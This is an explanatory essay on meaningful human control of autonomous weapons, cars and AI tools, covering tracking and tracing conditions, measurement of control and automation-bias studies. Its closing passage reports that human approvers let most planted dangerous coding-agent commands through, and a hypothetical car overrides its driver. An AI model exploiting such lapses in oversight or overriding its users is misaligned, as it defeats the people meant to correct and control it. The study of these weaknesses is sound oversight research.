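Modern compatibilism avoids all of these results, which is a good reason for engineers and lawmakers to use it, but it will not persuade everyone who objects to autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note in a footnote that the libertarian idea often lies behind the claim that such weapons are wrong in themselves. People who hold that view can reply that the two philosophers picked a theory under which delegation is permissible, but did not show that the theory is right to permit it.

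They then treat the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. They borrow this idea from philosophers of mind who believe that human thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and its tools. When the artillery officer's loitering munition destroys a truck, for example, the process behind the strike includes the officer's assessment, the settings, the sensor and the software. We can then examine the whole process as Fischer and Ravizza examine a person's deliberation, by checking whether it responds to reasons and whether it is somebody's own.

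This inherits a weakness of the original theory. *State of the Art* points out that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to say where one mechanism ends and another begins, and they rely on examples. That may be tolerable for a single mind, but it matters a great deal for a weapon. The munition's sensor alone responds to hardly anything of moral importance, but the sensor, the officer, a legal adviser and a radio link together respond to much more. A manufacturer who wanted to pass the test would therefore count them all as one mechanism.

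### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define "responds to reasons" more exactly. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. In their example, you are watching a Wimbledon final that Roger Federer is about to win against Rafael Nadal, and you leave the room to get coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC starts showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes, and he does win. Your belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because you based it on last year's match.

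Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged text from a 1981 book, sets four conditions for knowing something:

1. It is true.
2. You believe it.
3. If it were not true, you would not believe it.
4. If it were true, you would believe it.

The Wimbledon belief fails the third condition, because you would have believed that Federer had won even if he had gone on to lose. The fourth condition adds a further test for a true belief you already hold, because it covers slightly different situations in which the thing is still true. Nozick takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers report that a dictator is dead and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. That person doesn't know it, because they would have dropped the belief like everyone else if they had heard the denials. Nozick says that a belief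 *tracks* the truth when it meets the third and fourth conditions.

Only situations close to the actual one count. If you look at a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies, you don't know that it is a barn, because you could easily have been looking at a copy. Copies in another country wouldn't stop you from knowing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two conditions to a soldier's method for finding out whether children are present at a target. The conditions require that the method would report no children if there were none, and would report children if there were any. A method that never reports children would meet the first of these conditions but not the second.

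A standard criticism of Nozick's theory, explained in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998), is that it allows someone to know that two things are both true without knowing one of them. Suppose a munition reports "a rocket launcher with no civilians nearby". If that were false, the most likely reason might be that there was no launcher, which the sensor is good at detecting. The munition would then track the combined statement. But it might still be unable to detect civilians, and would report none even if a family were beside the launcher. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject Nozick's theory, but it also gives engineers a reason to test the machine separately on every fact that matters morally.

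Tracking the facts is half of what the condition requires. The system must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people and carry them out. In its formal wording, a decision-making system has to be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and this must be demonstrable and verifiable, however many layers of software and machinery lie between a person and the final effect. As a test, this gives two conditionals:

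- If the morally relevant facts were different, the system would register the difference, and its behaviour would change wherever the difference called for it.
- If the moral reasons of the relevant people were different, its behaviour would change to match.

The paper illustrates the second half with a target where there turn out to be no children, only young men carrying explosives. This example blurs the two halves, because a fact about the target has changed and the reasons have changed with it. A ceasefire agreed half an hour after the officer launches the munition separates them better. The launcher is still in the square, so the sensor detects nothing new, but the officer no longer has any reason to destroy it. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the munition will attack anyway. It tracks the facts in front of it and the officer's reasons at launch, but not the officer's current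 reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in footnotes that a system can meet the tracking condition without any moral understanding of its own, so long as its behaviour varies with the reasons of people who have such understanding. A thermostat-like device could pass if its task were simple enough. They add that tracking also depends on what the users know. For example, if a cockpit gauge always shows ten per cent more fuel than there is in the tank, it tracks the fuel for an old crew who know about the error and correct for it, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. A change of staff can therefore remove control even if nobody changes the machine.

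The account does not specify how reliable the tracking must be. Systems that work with probabilities can qualify, and people have to choose a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, says it is unclear whether control is all or nothing. The use of thresholds suggests that responsiveness comes in degrees and that somebody must decide where control begins.

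### Wolves, huskies and snow

Good results are not enough to show that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not.

Suppose we test such a classifier on 1,000 photographs and compare it with one that relies on the animal and is right nine times out of ten on any background. The numbers in this table are invented.

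| Photographs | Number | Snow classifier right | Animal classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Wolf on grass | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Husky on grass | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Husky on snow | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 900 |

The snow classifier is right 98 per cent of the time and the other classifier 90 per cent, so anyone choosing by accuracy would choose the snow classifier. But it gets every husky on snow and every wolf on grass wrong. Moving a husky in the test from grass to snow would change the classifier's answer, even though the animal is the same. If both classifiers were given 100 huskies and 100 wolves at a sledge race, all on snow, the snow classifier would call every animal a wolf and be right 100 times out of 200, which is no better than chance. The other would be right 180 times.

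In the paper's version of the test, a system tracks wolves if it correctly labels a wolf when shown one, would still do so against many other backgrounds, and would not call a husky a wolf against any of them. The snow classifier usually meets the first requirement but fails the other two. Accuracy averages over the cases that happened to be in the test data, whereas tracking concerns what the system would do in cases that could easily have been there instead.

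The classifier existed, though it was cruder than the philosophers' retelling suggests. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained it on 20 photographs and deliberately made it bad to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the researchers showed the students which parts of each picture had produced the answer, only three still did, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

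The same paper contains a less artificial case. A program had learned to sort internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, in a collection where author names and message headers were strong clues to the topic. It scored 94.0 per cent on further posts from that collection but 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere. After the researchers removed many of the misleading clues, a second version scored lower on the posts (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 per cent). Here too, people relying on test accuracy alone would have chosen the worse program. This helps to explain why the tracking condition requires responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify, since a program can score well without being responsive.

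It is harder to say how many unusual cases a system must handle. Nozick counted only close possibilities, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the classifier to succeed "in a great variety of possible worlds". But they also let designers pass the test by changing the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it drives in a separate lane where it never meets one. In Nozick's terms, the lane makes meeting a cyclist a distant possibility, like a papier-mâché barn in another country. The artillery officer does something similar by sending the munition over a stretch of front that civilians have left. This approach is sensible, but it works only while the separation holds, so somebody has to keep checking it.

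### Tracing

The second condition develops the idea that the process must be the person's own. It uses an old idea from the theory of responsibility. A drunk driver may be too drunk at the moment of the crash to respond to reasons, and so lack the control that responsibility requires. We blame the driver anyway, because their responsibility *traces* back to their earlier choice to drink, when they were sober and knew they would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace to that person instead.

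With machines, the tracing has to run through several people and the equipment between them. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from each other in an emergency. When there are only split seconds to act, pilots defer to the system by default, but they may override it, for instance when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding theirs. A pilot who sees that an override is necessary but finds that the cockpit makes it impossible is "locked in". Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that this pilot may still be responsible, because pilots ought to check beforehand, or have others check for them, whether their equipment will let them do what they may have to do.

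But the pilot cannot inspect everything and has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If the pilot made every reasonable check and the fault lay in the design, responsibility traces further back, to whoever failed to understand what they were building. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. The Geneva group removed explainability from its 2026 report, which makes this duty harder to insist on for weapons.

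The formal condition requires that what the system does is traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of one or more people who design it or interact with it. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
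- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may fairly judge them, for instance by blaming them, in view of the system's effects and their own part in it.

The *same* person must meet both requirements. The paper describes programmers who know a weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon, because they had too little training. The two groups together meet both requirements, but no single person does, so a responsibility gap opens even though nobody intended any misuse.

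Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders in 2018 could meet the condition. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. This includes how its accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate, whether it can obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether somebody could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained. An official procedure can require a general to assess all of this without giving the general the ability to do so.

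The words "in a position to understand" are ambiguous. A commander who has the manual but never opens it is arguably in a position to understand the weapon, and so would meet the condition. But the paper's discussion of commanders sets a stricter standard, under which a system may be out of control if they do not actually perceive its actions as their own. The objection to Fischer and Ravizza then returns, because a careless commander might seem to escape blame through carelessness. The best reply is that the condition can also be used as a test before anyone deploys a system. If no one understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, the army should not deploy it. Like the drunk driver, anyone who deploys it anyway can be held responsible for that decision.

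### What follows for control

On this account, **operational control** is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell had insisted that somebody must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda had replied that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that distance in time and space does not destroy control, but they do not assume that existing procedures will be good enough for every future weapon. They also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition in any unstructured setting. Operational control is not enough in the button-presser's case because pressing the button affects neither how the weapon responds to facts and reasons nor who understands it.

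The system may track the reasons of a designer, a programmer or a legislator rather than those of its operator. A self-driving car should obey society's traffic laws, and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. If the car refuses to speed for a driver who is late for work, it is still under human control, though not that driver's. The definition does not specify whose reasons are relevant, and a footnote leaves this to be decided case by case. That makes the account flexible, but it also allows an assessor to choose the person whose reasons happen to fit what the machine did. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how later philosophers have tried to narrow the choice, partly by sorting reasons according to how close they are to the action.

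Tracing needs only one suitable person, so the condition is practical even for a system that thousands of people helped to build, without anyone having to show that all of them understood it. But it demands a lot of that person, and may demand more than anyone can manage as systems become more complicated.

A system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. In the paper's example, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, because it responds to the battlefield features the commander cares about, its behavior reflects the commander's reasons, and the commander fully understands it.

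This verdict is awkward for a condition about *moral* reasons. The two philosophers themselves say that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms a system should follow. If unlawful reasons are not relevant, the weapon fails the tracking condition, and a war criminal could plead that it was out of control. If they are relevant, passing the test does not show that a weapon respects the law. The paper accepts the second result, probably rightly, because a standard meant to preserve responsibility should not excuse this commander. Lawmakers therefore need separate rules about what people may use a controlled system for.

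### Are the two conditions enough?

In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, and so does *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper on how to build systems that meet them. So a system that fails either condition is not under meaningful human control, but one that meets both might still not be. The 2018 paper is less careful when it discusses cases, and treats the unlawful weapon as under control because it meets both conditions. That follows only if the conditions are also sufficient.

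When several people are involved, a system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions through different people, which is a reason to doubt that meeting both is enough for meaningful human control. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, both parts of guidance control concern one person: the process responds to Matilda's reasons and is her own. But a munition might faithfully carry out the wishes of a commander who doesn't know how it recognises targets. The only person who understands it might be an engineer at the manufacturer, who also accepts that others may blame them for what it does. The munition meets both formal conditions because it tracks the commander's reasons and its conduct traces to the engineer's understanding, yet nobody both understands it and decides how to use it. If it hits a civilian van, the engineer's willingness to accept blame does not make it fair to put all the blame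 on them.

One repair would be to require that the person who understands the system also has the power to restrict it, change it or stop its use. Requiring that person to be the one whose reasons the system tracks would be too strict, because a legislator whose traffic laws a car obeys will rarely know how the car works. The 2018 paper comes close to requiring this power when it says, outside the formal condition, that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. If that remark is part of the condition, the engineer has to be able to keep the munition away from a commander who doesn't understand it, and it isn't enough that the engineer can be blamed afterwards.

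## Whose reasons count, and can control be measured?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required an automated system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but they did not specify whose reasons are relevant. Later work has narrowed the choice, but someone still has to make it on moral or political grounds. Measuring control requires a similar judgment, because engineers can score parts of it only after deciding which failures matter most.

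### Near and remote reasons

A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, and also to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the "accordion effect", because the description of a single action can stretch to include more of the reasons behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, use the idea to sort the reasons a system might track. *Proximal* reasons are close to a single action, like wanting to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and further from it, like wanting to arrive safely or to obey the law.

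Traffic psychologists already had a similar scheme. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into operational control (steering and braking), tactical manoeuvres and strategic planning. On that model, a passenger who picks a destination has some control of the car, even without knowing how it gets there. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard for control is too weak. Michon's model also stops at the driver's own plans, while their scale extends to other people's norms and values.

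Time and complexity determine where a reason belongs on the scale. The plan to go home usually comes before the decision to brake at a junction and includes that decision as one of its parts. For timing, only the order of the reasons matters, not the length of the delay before the action. An engineer on Earth who wants to steer a Mars vehicle away from a crater has to wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the engineer's wish to avoid the crater is still the most proximal reason.

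The scale also helps identify who could be in control. Drivers typically supply the most proximal reasons, and lawmakers supply distal ones through rules that limit everyone's plans. A manufacturer can also be a controller, because its designers' intentions shape how the car responds to everyone else.

### A car that obeys its driver and still fails

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to *dual-mode* cars, which switch between human and automatic driving. In 2016 a Tesla Model S was driving on "autopilot" when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The sensors did not recognise the lorry, and the crash killed the driver. Tesla argued that the driver should have been supervising the car and had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

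If only proximal reasons count, the car did everything its driver asked. It would slow down when he pressed the brake, turn when he turned the wheel, and hand back control when he touched either. If he had braked in time, it would have stopped. But he also wanted to reach his destination alive, and the car twice failed to respond to that reason. It did not detect the lorry, and before that it did not detect that he was in no position to step in. A system that had noticed this could have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

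Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a *control gap*. The design let the driver stop looking after his own safety without making sure the car would do it for him. So more human intervention does not always mean more control. A car that could recognise an unresponsive driver and pull over would be more automated than the Tesla and more responsive to what its driver wanted.

They suggest two rules that such a car could follow:

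1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Two hypothetical drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy insists on driving by hand in thick fog, and the car lets her. When a wreck appears in her lane, the car cuts the engine and swerves around it, because her intention to drive straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home. John later reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He doesn't feel like stopping, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan for the evening.

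Lucy's case is easy to accept because both reasons are hers. John, in his car, is like the pilot whose cockpit makes a necessary override impossible. If he had a badly injured child in the back seat, he would have an excellent reason to drive on but no way to act on it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for cars like John's, and that other rules could give more weight to individual freedom.

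The rules also treat more distal reasons as more important. A driver's hope of promotion is more distal than a wish to stop because a passenger feels sick, but few people would want the car to continue to the office. The accordion effect makes this worse, because John can move his reason further up the scale by saying that he is going home to rest before operating on patients in the morning, rather than just that he is going home. The scale is useful for listing reasons that a designer might overlook, but it does not establish which should take priority.

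### What people want and what they have reason to do

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use "reasons" for intentions, plans, goals and norms. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the word covers two things. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, which on Davidson's account is a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anybody notices it. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day is going to be dry, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. People can make such mistakes about immediate choices, such as a single turn, and about long-term ones, such as a career.

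In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Atay Kozlovski (2025) describes a case in which the two readings lead to different conclusions. A gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where they mean to gamble away their child's college fund, and the car takes them there. The car has tracked its passenger's reasons if motivating reasons count, but not if normative reasons count, because the child's future weighs heavily against the trip and made no difference to what the car did.

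Veluwenkamp argues for the normative reading. The tracking condition gets much of its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Under theories of that kind, a drug addict who cannot act on the good reasons for stopping is excused. But the addict does respond to motivating reasons: a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. If responding to those reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control. Anyone who prefers the motivating reading therefore needs another explanation of why tracking matters for responsibility.

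The normative reading also has problems. Kozlovski doubts that a car should refuse to take an adult to a casino, although refusing to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge seems sensible. One could plausibly reply that an adult's right to choose a destination is itself a strong normative reason. But people will disagree about how strong it is, and the designer has to pick an answer before the car leaves the factory.

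Veluwenkamp points out a second drawback. Supporters of the account have used tracking to work out who is responsible: if the car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver controls it and is responsible for what it does. This works only if reasons belong to particular people. Classical utilitarians think everyone has the same moral reason, which is to bring about as much happiness as possible. On this view, I should visit my mother only because the visit would do some good, and anybody who could do the same good has an equally strong reason. Philosophers call such reasons *agent-neutral*. If all moral reasons are like this, the operator has no moral reasons that the designer lacks, so the fact that a system tracks those reasons does not show which person is responsible.

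Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would make a design standard depend on one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the theory of responsibility would then no longer support their view. Or they could leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition and use tracking only to check that a system responds to good reasons and to the facts.

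Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, and it does seem to have the least serious drawbacks. It also avoids the awkward conclusion that a weapon is under meaningful human control when its commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition because nothing justified the attack, but the commander is still to blame because the outcome traces to someone who understood the weapon. The drawback is that a system can be out of control in this sense while somebody is fully responsible for what it does.

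### From conditions to checklists

Designers need something more concrete to check. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. It has an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already specify the conditions in which an automated car can drive itself, and this extends the specification to the situations in which it ought to.
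2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge.
3. The people who are responsible have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to human decisions, and the people who made those decisions knew that they were morally responsible for them.

One of their two examples is an employer who uses software to score video interviews for traits such as creativity, based on facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software was trained on interviews with current staff and their annual reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and receives only a list of names. A manager who signs off on that list has the authority to hire but little ability to control the selection, because the list doesn't show why anyone was rejected. If the software's creativity score only measures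 a way of smiling, the second property is missing too.

The third property comes closest to a test because it requires that nobody have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The driver of a dual-mode car, for example, has full responsibility and the authority to take the wheel at any time. But a driver who has done nothing for an hour and gets a warning at the last second may be unable to take over. The manufacturer has then assigned a responsibility that the driver cannot meet.

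With this approach, designers and the people affected assess the whole arrangement, including training and company procedures, through discussion rather than on a numerical scale. Each of the four properties comes in degrees. A complete lack of any one rules out meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it. The car and the hiring software are imagined scenarios, so no trial results show whether different assessors would reach the same verdict.

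Simeon Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) offers nine principles and a procedure for drawing a map of control. The analyst starts with the machine, its user and any remote supervisor, then adds the designers, the people who train users and the machine's surroundings, and finally regulators and society. For each person or organisation on the map, the analyst asks how they can influence the machine, whether they know enough to do it well and how they could improve. In a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, the map should show when a doctor must approve a diagnosis and whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier answers for a wrong one.

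The result is a diagram rather than a score, and the hospital example illustrates the approach without testing it. Calvert does describe an earlier "cascade model" for automated driving that scores how much control each person involved can exert, but it covers only the tracing condition. Calvert finds tracking harder to capture because someone must first define and validate the human reasons separately for each system.

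Calvert counts learning as a way to increase control, both when users gain experience and when an AI system improves itself from past events. The second claim is doubtful, because that kind of learning created the responsibility gap in Matthias's Mars example. A car that learns to brake earlier may be safer, but its driver has an outdated idea of what it will do. An update should count as a gain in control only if the people who rely on the system also learn about it.

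A simpler scheme comes from a review by Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*. They break control into understanding what the system does, being able to intervene, and being able to trace responsibility afterwards. Intervention has to change the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis and corrects it, the corrected version must be the one that takes effect. How much authority people should keep depends on the risk of the task, on a scale with three levels:

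| Risk | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Data entry, basic customer support | The AI |
| Moderate | Shopping suggestions, content moderation | The AI proposes and people supervise |
| High | Surgical robots, autonomous weapons | People, with AI as a support tool |

The scale rates how much human involvement a task calls for rather than how much control people have over it. A hospital could put a person in charge of every high-risk decision and still end up with Article 36's button-presser. The top level is also stricter than the original account, because the missile-defence systems that Horowitz and Scharre counted as under control would fail it.

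### Scoring control

Emanuele Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* treats control as a matter of degree. Scientists have more control over a method the more closely it responds to the standards of their field and the better they can explain how it reached its results.

How much control people have also depends on what they are trying to do. In cancer research, a machine-learning model may use so many features that biologists cannot match them to the genes and processes that would make up an explanation. They then cannot check the model against their standards for explaining cancer. If they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can compare the model's answers with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the tracking condition can be met. Because the verdict on the same model changes with its use, a rating of control means little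 without a stated purpose.

Ratti adds that the purpose itself may shift. Biologists who adopt these models may start to care more about classification, because the models are good at classifying and bad at explaining. The models would then meet the biologists' standards partly because the biologists had switched to standards the models could meet.

Some parts of control can be measured. One is the ability to detect a driver who cannot take over, which the Tesla lacked. In an example with invented figures, engineers test two monitoring systems on 1,000 drives, in 100 of which the driver is unfit to take the wheel.

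| | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit drivers detected | 90 | 60 |
| Unfit drivers missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 15 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recall (share of unfit drivers detected) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Combined score, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Combined score, β = 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The combined score is the *F-beta measure*, which Ratti uses to show how values enter into machine learning. It is equal to

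(1 + β²) × detected ÷ [(1 + β²) × detected + β² × missed + false alarms]

The number β sets how much a missed driver matters compared with a false alarm. When β is 1, the two count equally and the lenient monitor scores higher. When β is 2, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, and the strict monitor scores 450 ÷ (450 + 40 + 90), or 0.78, well above the lenient one. The strict monitor starts to score higher once a miss counts about 1.35 times as much as a false alarm.

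Further testing would make the figures in the upper rows more precise, but it would not determine β, which depends on how bad it is to force a competent driver off the road compared with leaving an incapable one in charge. A commuter tired of false alarms might choose a low value, while a family in the next lane would probably want a high one. The engineers also had to decide what "unfit" means before counting anything. So the score already depends on somebody's answer to the question of whose reasons the car should track.

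People must also choose how to combine the scores for tracking and tracing. Suppose a car scores 0.9 for tracking but 0 for tracing, because nobody involved understands it. Both conditions are necessary, so the car is not under meaningful human control, yet the average score of 0.45 suggests moderate control. Using the lower score avoids this mistake but hides any improvement in the higher one. With either method, people would still have to choose a threshold for meaningful control.

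### When two legitimate controllers disagree

The two rules for dual-mode cars settle a conflict between a driver and the law by favouring the law, but they don't help when the conflicting reasons are equally remote. For example, a driver might stop responding on a motorway with no emergency lane. The road-safety agency wants the car to stop at once, while the motorway operator wants it to drive slowly to the next exit, because stationary cars cause collisions. Both are public bodies with a legitimate say, and both want to prevent deaths.

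Accident data might show that one policy is safer, but often the options are good in different ways and more information doesn't help. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages has a similar choice, since negotiation and punishment can both be defensible. Kozlovski thinks it absurd to expect a computer to find the best response by weighting each consideration.

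Kozlovski makes the same complaint about the proximity scale, arguing that engineers might have to invent a unit of measurement to assign each reason a "proximity value". This is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who want only to rank reasons by proximity and say that proximity is not an absolute value. But a ranking would not help on the motorway either, because the two bodies' reasons are about equally distant and distance does not measure importance.

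A moral operational design domain can remove some conflicts in advance. If the designers specify that the car should not evaluate a passenger's choice of destination, it will drive the gambler to the casino without taking the college fund into account. For the conflicts that remain, Kozlovski describes several responses without endorsing any. People can define what they are comparing more exactly, for example by deciding that "safer" means fewer deaths rather than fewer injuries. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person may instead *commit* to one option, and so create a new reason for it. Others would have the system make no recommendation. That is cautious, but it would make the system much less useful if such conflicts are common, and it would not work on the motorway, where the car has to act within seconds.

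The car cannot fully track both bodies' reasons, whatever it does. If its software always stops the car at once, the car would behave the same way even if the operator changed its mind, so the operator's reasons make no difference at that moment. Saying that a system is under human control therefore makes little sense without specifying who controls which decisions.

The choice also affects the tracing condition. Kozlovski considers an AI system that recommends giving an organ to one patient when it could reasonably have recommended another. The doctor has to be able to justify this, and citing the first patient's age is not enough if other factors favoured the second, so the doctor needs to know what trade-off the designers built in. Similarly, the two bodies in the motorway case, or someone with authority over both, should choose the rule before the cars are on the road and record who chose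 it. If a programmer picks a rule just to get the software finished, the car will track the programmer's reasons, and neither of the bodies that were supposed to decide will have done so.

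## Do the people put in charge really exercise control?

The people put in charge often do not exercise control, at least when their job is to approve a long series of machine recommendations. In experiments, supervisors let through many errors they had the power to stop, and in one large test they caught fewer the longer they worked. Specialists who review their own kind of work defer less to bad advice, and a few changes to how a system presents its advice have improved people's decisions.

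To test whether supervisors control a machine, the most useful experiments plant errors in its recommendations and count how many the supervisors catch. Counting how often supervisors agree with the machine is not enough, because a doctor who checks every recommendation from an excellent system and a doctor who reads none of them will both approve nearly everything. The two would act differently only when the system was wrong.

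### Deferring to the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures do not predict error rates in practice, because no clinic would keep a product that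 was wrong so often, but they do show that long experience gives only partial protection.

Military training may give some protection too. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

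The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, but the experiment cannot show that training is the reason.

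Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they over-trust them. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They analysed about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total, so their count probably includes rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and the participant had no reason to switch.

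Evidence from doctors is mixed. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. The researchers found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, but they did not test what doctors would have done with a wrong one.

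Who takes part may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. Online workers paid by the task have little reason to check anything, so they are a poor stand-in for radiologists but perhaps a fair one for employees with a daily quota of approvals.

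In courts, people clearly do change the outcome. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges in one trial followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies found frequent overrides. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But in one study of sentencing, the defendant's race helped to predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. An override shows that a person has influence, but it may make the decision worse.

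Supervisors may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. If that pattern were common, a high rate of intervention would be weak evidence of human control.

### Approving an AI agent's steps

An AI agent that writes software may ask permission many times an hour to run a command, delete a file or install a program. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of such requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each person's session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers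 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

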